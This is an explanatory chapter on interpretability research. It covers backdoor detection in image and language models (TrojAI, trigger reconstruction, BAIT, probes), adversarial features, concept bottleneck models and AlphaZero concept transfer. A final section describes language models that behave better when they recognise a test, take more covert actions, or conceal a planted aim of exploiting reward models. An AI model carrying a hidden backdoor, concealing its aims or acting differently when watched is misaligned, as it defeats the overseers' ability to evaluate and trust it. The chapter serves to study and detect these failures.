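Accuracy tests miss a planted backdoor because ordinary data do not contain its trigger, such as the misspelt address in the earlier loan example. A tester who suspects a backdoor could try likely triggers, but there are far too many to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments can receive 27 trillion different three-item sequences.

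In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that organisations often receive a model without access to its training data or process, so they have to inspect the model itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests with several partners. They produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, ranging from tiny malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters. In each round, research teams received labelled example models and then submitted software that estimated the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. The organisers ran this software on their own machines, so nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. Later rounds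 supplied fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

The planted behaviours varied. One object detector missed a zebra with a patch on it but found the rest of the herd. One language model answered questions correctly, then began advertising an invented product.

### Reconstructing a likely trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, starts from an answer and searches for a small change to the input that produces it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the simplest kind of image trigger as

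altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × p

where p is a pattern and m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. For each label t, the software looks for the m and p that minimise

average error in producing the answer t + λ × size of m

over a set of ordinary images. The first term pushes every image towards the label t, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers a small patch. The software uses the network's gradients to improve m and p step by step.

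Take an invented classifier of traffic signs, in which the correct label usually leads the others by 6 points. Changing an ordinary pixel shifts this lead by at most 0.05 points, so reversing the answer takes at least 120 pixels. But a backdoor has made the model so sensitive to a yellow square that each pixel of it shifts the lead by 0.5 points towards "speed limit", and 12 pixels are enough. An investigator who knows nothing about the square runs the search for every label:

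| Label the search aims for | Smallest patch that works on most images |
|---|---|
| Stop | 131 pixels |
| Give way | 126 pixels |
| Speed limit | 12 pixels |
| No entry | 122 pixels |
| Roundabout | 140 pixels |

Switching the model's output to one label takes about a tenth as many changed pixels as switching it to the others, which suggests a backdoor. The investigator can then paste the 12-pixel patch onto new photographs of other signs and count how many the model classifies as speed limits.

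This last step is a behavioural test. The search uses the network's internal calculations to find an input worth testing, much as LIME identified the word "Posting". Anyone can then check the result without understanding the search.

The search can be very slow. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, an early version of the method, takes more than eight days on a model with 250 labels. If a trigger works on only one kind of sign, the software may have to search every ordered pair of labels, which means 62,250 pairs for 250 labels. In one TrojAI round on object detection, teams had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. One team met the limit by dropping unpromising candidates early.

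Clean models can have small triggers too. If two speed limit signs differ by one digit, a patch over that digit can change the model's answer because the model correctly reads the altered sign. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a tool that compares the internal features a patch changes with those that normally distinguish the two labels. If the features are largely the same, Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17 to 41%.

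Searching for a small patch also fails if the trigger is not a patch. Some TrojAI triggers tinted the whole image, like a photo filter. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, study backdoors that respond to a natural kind of image outside the model's task, so there is no added pattern to reconstruct. They imagine a regulator that tests a supplier by ordering a model from it. The regulator trains fewer than 30 reference models on the same data, some with backdoors, and checks whether the supplier's model differs too much from the clean ones. This often separated clean models from backdoored ones completely. But the regulator must know the training data and the exact training method, and most buyers know neither.

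### Looking for traces in the parameters

The other main approach, weight analysis, examines a model's parameters without running the model. It computes statistics such as averages and extremes, and usually learns from example models which values suggest a backdoor.

A backdoor can be visible in the last layer of an image classifier, where each label has its own row of weights. The weights for a backdoored label tend to be larger, because the classifier has to assign that label both to its normal images and to any image containing the trigger. If the rows for five labels add up to 2.1, 1.9, 4.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the third label is suspicious. Some backdoors don't leave this clue because they mainly affect other properties of the layer.

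Yu and colleagues combined several such clues in a scanner for image classifiers. On a collection that included more than 5,000 models with backdoors, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. As with intrusion detectors, most alarms would still be false if backdoors were rare. If 100 of the 100,000 models on a sharing website had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 97 of them and about 949 clean models.

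Unusual weights are also poor evidence against a supplier, because they do not show what the backdoor does or what triggers it. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then confirming the result with trigger reconstruction. In the example, this would reduce the slow search from 100,000 models to 1,046.

### Results by type of model

TrojAI mainly scored detectors by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One column shows the best score in each round for trigger reconstruction and related methods, and the other shows one team's scores for weight analysis. The two columns do not always cover the same rounds.

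| Type of model | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 | Not listed |
| Object detectors | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Smaller text models | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agents that navigate simple worlds | 1.00 in both rounds | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| Malware and network traffic detectors | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | Not listed |

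The method that worked well on navigating agents measured how each part of an agent's surroundings affected its choices, without needing to recover a trigger. In one example, nearby lava counted against moving forward for a clean agent but not for an agent with a backdoor.

Weight analysis generally became less accurate as models grew, because a backdoor can be spread thinly over many parameters. Both approaches also needed retuning for new kinds of model. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to one round's examples, and that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

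An owner who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that remained. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% and keeps 90% of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the best entry listed for language models scored 0.52. A good score does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

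### Language models

A scanner called BAIT won TrojAI's language model rounds by reconstructing the planted response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed response makes each word of that response a strong cue for the next. BAIT therefore adds each vocabulary item, as a possible first word of the response, to many unrelated prompts and checks whether the model consistently continues with the same sequence. The organisers had noticed a similar pattern with triggers. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" tended to complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

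BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in the first of these rounds, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in three would have about a 9% chance of correctly passing all six. Across 125 models, most of them prepared by BAIT's developers, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. AUC does not give the false-positive rate, which depends on the score the user chooses as the threshold for raising an alarm.

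The planted phrases in that round were also unusually easy to find, because the responses were fixed word for word. The evaluators later took four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 other models, whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

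Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem and that traditional detection methods are "obsolete" for these models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect score is consistent with this conclusion because the test was small and simple. Safety training is not a reliable alternative to detection. In earlier experiments they describe, backdoors survived such training, and training models on adversarial inputs sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better.

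### Probes and features

The evaluators also tested whether a backdoor can be detected from a language model's activations. For each of 40 models, they derived a direction much as in the résumé study, by comparing its activations on inputs that trigger the backdoor with those on other inputs. A linear probe then scores a new input by its position along this direction.

The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The probes nearly always reached full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. Their AUC was 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger in training, and averaged 0.865 when it could appear later.

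A probe might do well just by detecting the last word of the trigger, so the evaluators added that word to the clean examples. Probes on the model's initial input then did no better than chance, but probes on later layers worked as well as before, which means they were detecting more than the word itself.

These probes address a different problem from BAIT, because building one requires examples of the trigger activating the backdoor. A company could use a probe to watch for attempts to activate a backdoor it had already found, but not to discover an unknown one.

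Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many small features, don't need such labels. The evaluators trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored to answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. Many of the resulting features looked meaningful and seemed to respond to quantities, past time or music.

To find out whether any feature represented the backdoor, the evaluators looked at which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in texts with and without the trigger. They measured the similarity of the two sets as

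overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If 60 features are active in both sets and 80 in at least one, the overlap is 0.75. A feature for the backdoor should have lowered the overlap more in the affected model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the evaluators compared harmless texts with one another. Although they knew exactly which word to look for, they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

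### Can people identify the trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools help people find planted faults. They put 12 backdoors into a classifier that recognised 1,000 kinds of object. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects in the photograph, so the classifier might label a picture containing a fork as "cicada".

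They first tried 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and measured how well each heat map highlighted the patch. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the model.

They then compared nine methods that generate images to push the model towards a chosen label, seven from earlier work and two of their own. None of the methods requires images containing the trigger. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

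No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. Showing people the output of all nine methods together worked best, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers. Pictures of what individual internal neurons responded to were less helpful than pictures made for the final label.

A real investigator would have a harder job. The researchers made the pictures for the label they knew each backdoor produced, but an investigator would have to consider 1,000 labels without a list of eight possible triggers.

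A follow-up competition in 2024 used the same 12 backdoors and four secret ones, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record, but that it was still difficult to help people identify triggers reliably.

The second-placed entry, FEUD, came from members of the TrojAI evaluation team. It reconstructs a rough trigger, uses another model to describe it in words, and then has an image generator redraw it more clearly. These are the shares of participants who recognised each of the 12 published triggers:

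| Type of trigger | Recognised by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley face 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

The overall average is about 45%, and for styles people did no better than guessing. For the apple they did much worse. The software had described its rough reconstruction as someone holding a blue and green object, and the redrawn pictures apparently misled people. An investigator who did not already know the answer could not tell the apple pictures from the successful ones.

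### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the right answer, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted shortcuts, so they can count the faults that an explanation misses. They can also compare tools on the same task and, if they include clean models as TrojAI did, count false alarms. In the autoencoder experiment, the features looked convincing, and only a known backdoor could reveal that they had not helped.

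Success on such a test may not carry over to natural faults. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so natural faults may be much harder to find. A tool that fails on planted faults therefore seems unlikely to do better on natural ones. Casper and colleagues nonetheless caution against dismissing a tool because of its results on 12 backdoors and a multiple-choice survey. Developers can also tune their tools to a published test, and the competitors in 2024 knew 12 of the 16 answers in advance.

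Natural faults make the scoring of detectors less certain. TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The tests counted these as false alarms because nobody had planted a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. A buyer deciding whether the model is safe to use would therefore still want to know about the shortcut.

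## Matching model concepts to human concepts in images and chess

People can object to a classifier that associates cows with grass because they have a concept of grass and know that cows also stand on roads. If all of a model's internal categories matched ones that people use, experts could check its reasoning, correct its mistakes and predict where it would fail. Image classifiers do not develop such categories by default. Some of the patterns they rely on mean nothing to people, and attackers can exploit these patterns.

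### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers respond to real patterns in such adversarial inputs. Researchers had previously mostly treated these inputs as aberrations, caused for example by statistical flukes in the training data.

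They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With y = +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of [ lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Take an invented classifier that adds up two features and answers "dog" if the total is positive:

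| | Shape of the ears | Faint pixel pattern | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | Dog |
| The same photograph after an attack | 0.9 | −2 | −1.1 | Cat |

The ears and the faint pattern predict the label equally well on ordinary photographs, so training for accuracy doesn't favor the ears. But the attacker can reverse the pattern without anyone noticing, and can hardly change the ears.

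To test whether real classifiers work like this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every photograph in a training set until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label. A photograph of a dog might be classified as a cat, for example, though people would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the wrong labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new classifier should have scored no better than 10%, the rate for guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

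| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The new classifiers must have learned mainly from the invisible alterations, and what they learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

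This also explains why an attack designed for one model often fools others. Models trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered photographs, and attacks designed for the original model most often fooled the types that learned most from those photographs.

As long as a model relies on patterns that people cannot perceive, an explanation that people understand must leave out part of what the model does. A method that cleans up a heat map to make it look sensible may hide patterns the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build human preferences about features into training, and cannot add them afterwards. One way is to train on images altered to fool the model, which makes the model rely less on fragile patterns. This can reduce accuracy, because those patterns help predict the label.

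Later papers dispute how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the fragile patterns are less useful than natural ones, because a model can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for such bugs, so their account explains many adversarial inputs but not all of them. They reached it by retraining models and measuring their accuracy, which did not require identifying any of the patterns.

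### Concept bottleneck models

One way to build in human categories is to make the model use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided an image model into two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, and the second predicts the label from that list without access to the image:

image → concepts → label

They tried this on two tasks. One was to identify the birds in 11,788 photographs from 200 possible species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-point scale, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Both data sets included the correct concepts for each training image.

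Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the true concepts. They can also train them in sequence, so that the second part learns from the first part's predictions, or train both at once by minimising

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

A large λ keeps the concepts close to their human meaning. A small one lets the model adjust them to improve the label.

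| Training | Wrong bird species | Typical error in the arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Two parts in sequence | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Both at once | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary model without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

These results were encouraging for interpretable models in 2020, since earlier concept models had performed much worse than ordinary networks. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees. On knees, the version trained in sequence matched the ordinary model with only about a quarter of the data. Building the concepts in also worked better than searching for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to find the bird concepts in an ordinary model's activations, the probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

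The main attraction is that an expert can correct a concept and see the label change. If the model predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees only a flaw in the image, the radiologist can set that concept to zero, and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. This changes the result for one patient, whereas the physicians who edited the pneumonia curves changed the model for every patient. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, though several groups of concepts had to be corrected to make much difference.

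No radiologist took part, and real ones would make mistakes. The bird results are even more optimistic, because the researchers had cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

Using concepts also made models somewhat less reliant on image backgrounds as a shortcut. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary model got 62.7% of species wrong and the best bottleneck models 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the part of the bottleneck model that predicts concepts was trained on each one against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models' error rate was still poor, and the behavioural test of swapping backgrounds exposed the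 shortcut in both kinds of model.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

However, when Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with a very small λ, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. The second part of the model had evidently learned to use the numbers labelled "bone spur" and "joint space" as measures of something else.

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the first part gives "black wings" a probability of 0.98 for crows and 0.91 for blackbirds. A birdwatcher would read both as "yes". But the second part can learn that 0.98 means crow and 0.91 means blackbird, and this difference has nothing to do with wings. If the birdwatcher changes 0.91 to 1 to confirm that a blackbird's wings are black, the model may call the bird a crow.

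*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the problem with artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. A model that passed probabilities to its second part still classified well. When it could pass only yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should with uninformative concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that restricting the model to yes-or-no values may not fully solve the problem. For example, a model with 112 such concepts, whose two parts are trained together, could encode the species in a few wrong answers.

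The simplest measure of leakage, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is

leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts

with negative values counted as zero. If two species share all their listed concepts and are equally common, nobody can tell them apart from the list more than half the time. A model that does so 90% of the time must be getting the information some other way.

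Recent remedies restrict what can pass through the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* limits which concepts may influence each other and the label. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty for information beyond the concepts, and reports less leakage on three image data sets for every design it tested. Concept embedding models represent each concept with many numbers to regain accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage.

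A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The original design scored 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts did not explain the label. An auditor therefore needs to measure leakage and also check that changing a concept changes the answer.

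Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. A strict bottleneck can be no better than its list of concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that relying on the list alone can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts extra information about the label if developers control it and the list is incomplete, but rejects leakage between concepts. That distinction makes sense for anyone who wants to correct the model. If the number for wing colour also carries information about the beak, a birdwatcher who corrects the wing colour unknowingly changes the beak information too. Koh and colleagues had suggested a separate channel from the image to the label for whatever the concepts miss. People then know where the extra information is, but the channel may also carry information about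 the listed concepts, which would weaken the effect of correcting them.

Models that use named concepts still have the security problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists fragility to small changes in the input among their five main weaknesses, along with leakage and unpredictable corrections. The first part of a bottleneck model is still a neural network and may recognise "black wings" by a pattern that people cannot see.

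### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

People can also teach a model how their categories relate without naming any of them. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person picks which of three pictures belongs least. Image models often group dog breeds well but handle broader categories poorly. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which resemble them in colour, texture or background.

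The researchers began with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. Take a large vision model as the teacher and adjust its representations with a single linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, so that its choices match people's. The training also takes account of how uncertain people were likely to be about each choice.
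2. Use the adjusted teacher to sort about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters.
3. Draw ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each choice.
4. Train other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The probability that two pictures belong together depends on their similarity s, which is the product of their representations:

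P(pair) = exp(s of that pair) / sum of exp(s) over all three pairs

If a dog and a lizard have a similarity of 2, the lizard and a fern 1, and the dog and the fern 0, the probability of being the odd one out is about 67% for the fern, 24% for the dog and 9% for the lizard. The model should therefore give the fern the highest probability, but not one close to 100%.

To test the retrained models, the team collected new judgements from people (473, according to the paper's 2024 preprint). Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

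| Type of comparison | Models before | Models after | One person compared with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between classes | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the worst model did barely better than guessing on broad categories. After retraining, the models agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did. They therefore predict the average answer well, but this does not mean that they understand the categories better than people do. The retrained models also tended to be uncertain about the comparisons that took people longest, which was hardly the case for broad categories before retraining.

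The training made the models more useful for other tasks. When they learned new classes from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. It also rose in every test in which the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a class. On a collection of natural photographs that often fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These photographs are unaltered, so the gain is evidence that the models handle unusual scenes better, but not that they resist an attacker who changes pixels.

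Google DeepMind (2025), where much of the team works, described the research as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems. The experiments provide better evidence of reliability than of trust, because they measured accuracy and agreement with people but not whether anyone became better at predicting or correcting the models' mistakes. People can benefit from this training without interpreting a model's representations.

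### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, so human players can learn from it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had developed many concepts that human players use, although it was trained without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players do not have.

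They represented a concept as a direction in the activations, like the directions for race and gender in the résumé study, but had no labelled examples from which to derive it. They used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For each position, the researchers looked for the simplest direction v that separates the chosen continuation from a worse one:

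minimise the total size of v's coordinates, such that v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(worse) at every step

Here z stands for the activations at each step of a continuation. The direction might represent something the plan increases, such as control of space. If the inequality is reversed, the direction represents something the plan avoids.

This produced many directions, most of them useless, so the researchers applied two filters. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions of the same kind. They kept only concepts on which the weaker version had started out agreeing with the final one less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For novelty, they calculated

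novelty = error in rebuilding v from human games − error in rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

and rejected another 27.1% of the remainder, which human games could account for at least as well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

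| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess teachers value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so most players would reject the exchange at once. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed ideas about which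 principles apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines them more freely.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. There were only four players, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, although players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The experiment with the weaker AlphaZero did include a comparison with random positions, and training on the concept worked better. The scores also cannot show that the grandmasters acquired the same concept that the direction represents. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

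### Whether people need new words

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that we will need names for machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. A researcher who finds a part of a network that responds to positive reviews may call it a "sentiment neuron" and then assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind the researcher that it probably doesn't. Unlike a complete account of the network's calculations, the word could also be short enough to use in ordinary sentences and general enough to be worth learning.

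Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but should widen as machines exceed it. This is their reply to the objection that the concepts will converge as models improve. They also concede that people may be able to describe any new concept with existing words, but say that a long description is too clumsy to think with. For example, people could describe a house each time instead of using the word, but they would then find it hard to form the concept of a "houseboat".

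To show how a new word might work, they added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved as before on prompts without the word. One new word meant roughly "make sure the answer has the required length". Gemma had never met the length requirements in the test prompts, but with the new word it met them much more often. Another word meant "varied". When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

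Those two words convey human concepts to the model. Only the third experiment went in the other direction, using a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when prompts asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not "good", it refused on safety grounds. This revealed that Gemma often rated refusals lowest. But Hewitt and colleagues explained the finding in ordinary English, so it is weak evidence that existing words are insufficient. The chess study is better evidence, because the researchers tried to describe a concept and were not satisfied with the result.

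### When human concepts are the right standard

Matching human concepts is clearly an advantage when those concepts define the task. Doctors grade arthritis by bone spurs and joint space, so a model that reaches the right grade some other way has not used the findings that the grade is supposed to summarise. Koh and colleagues recommend concept models for such tasks. Matching human concepts also helps people catch mistakes, because a radiologist can check a bone spur but not a faint pattern of pixels.

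The case for a strict bottleneck is weaker when the task is to predict an outcome that doesn't depend on human judgment. If a hospital wanted to predict which patients would need a knee replacement, the ten concepts on the radiologists' list might leave out an early sign of damage, and a strict bottleneck would discard it. A leaky model could then be informative. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* suggests that when predicted concepts are more useful than the true ones, experts should consider whether to revise the list.

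Human labels can also introduce errors into a model. Because bird concepts were labelled by majority vote, the models were taught that every crow has black wings, even if some crows in the photographs did not. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that similarity judgements may vary between cultures and that human judgement is full of flaws, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. Their method turns the choices of 12,340 people into ten million training examples, which would spread any bias those people shared. This may do little harm with pictures of objects, but a model trained the same way on judgements about people could acquire the judges' stereotypes.

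When a chess model's move conflicts with a human principle, players can settle the disagreement by playing on. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice violates such a principle but wins, so the principle is wrong in that position. In medicine, a faint pattern in an X-ray that predicts disease might be an early symptom that no doctor has noticed, or a trace of the scanner used in the ward for the sickest patients. Neither would match radiologists' existing concepts, so requiring the model to use only familiar concepts would exclude both. Testing the model on X-rays from other hospitals and following what happens to the patients could distinguish them, though this takes longer than playing out a chess game.

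## Auditing language models for hidden aims

Finding out why a language model behaves well is harder than finding out whether a faint pattern in an X-ray was a symptom, which doctors can do by following their patients. Suppose a model that answers customers' questions never deceives anyone during a test. It may have learned to avoid deception, or to avoid it only when someone is likely to check. Both versions would give the same answers in the test, but only the first would still avoid deception afterwards.

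A hidden aim is a goal that a model acquired in training, that its developers did not intend, and that it does not disclose when asked. An alignment audit searches for such aims. Auditors can look for them in the model's written reasoning, though the résumé experiments showed that this reasoning can leave out what decided an answer. Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in others. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's attempts to shape the character of its Claude models have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

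### When a model recognises a test

Tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is in one. If r is the share of tests that the model recognises, then

measured misbehaviour = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 20% of all others (the numbers are invented). If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 2.9%. If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves in about 19% of real tasks. More tests of the same kind would still give a rate of about 2.9%.

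OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found in 2025 that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the models in the study, including o3, often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that safety training made such remarks more common. The models took more covert actions when the researchers deleted these remarks and fewer when they inserted them. A model that behaves better after safety training may therefore have learned to follow the rules, to spot tests, or both.

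One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri uses one language model to invent scenarios and play them out with another. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a version released in January 2026, with changes meant to make tests harder to recognise. But even if a model doesn't say that it's being tested, a developer can't be sure that the test is realistic enough.

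### Four teams look for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which developers use in training to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of producing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, rather than a list of habits. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

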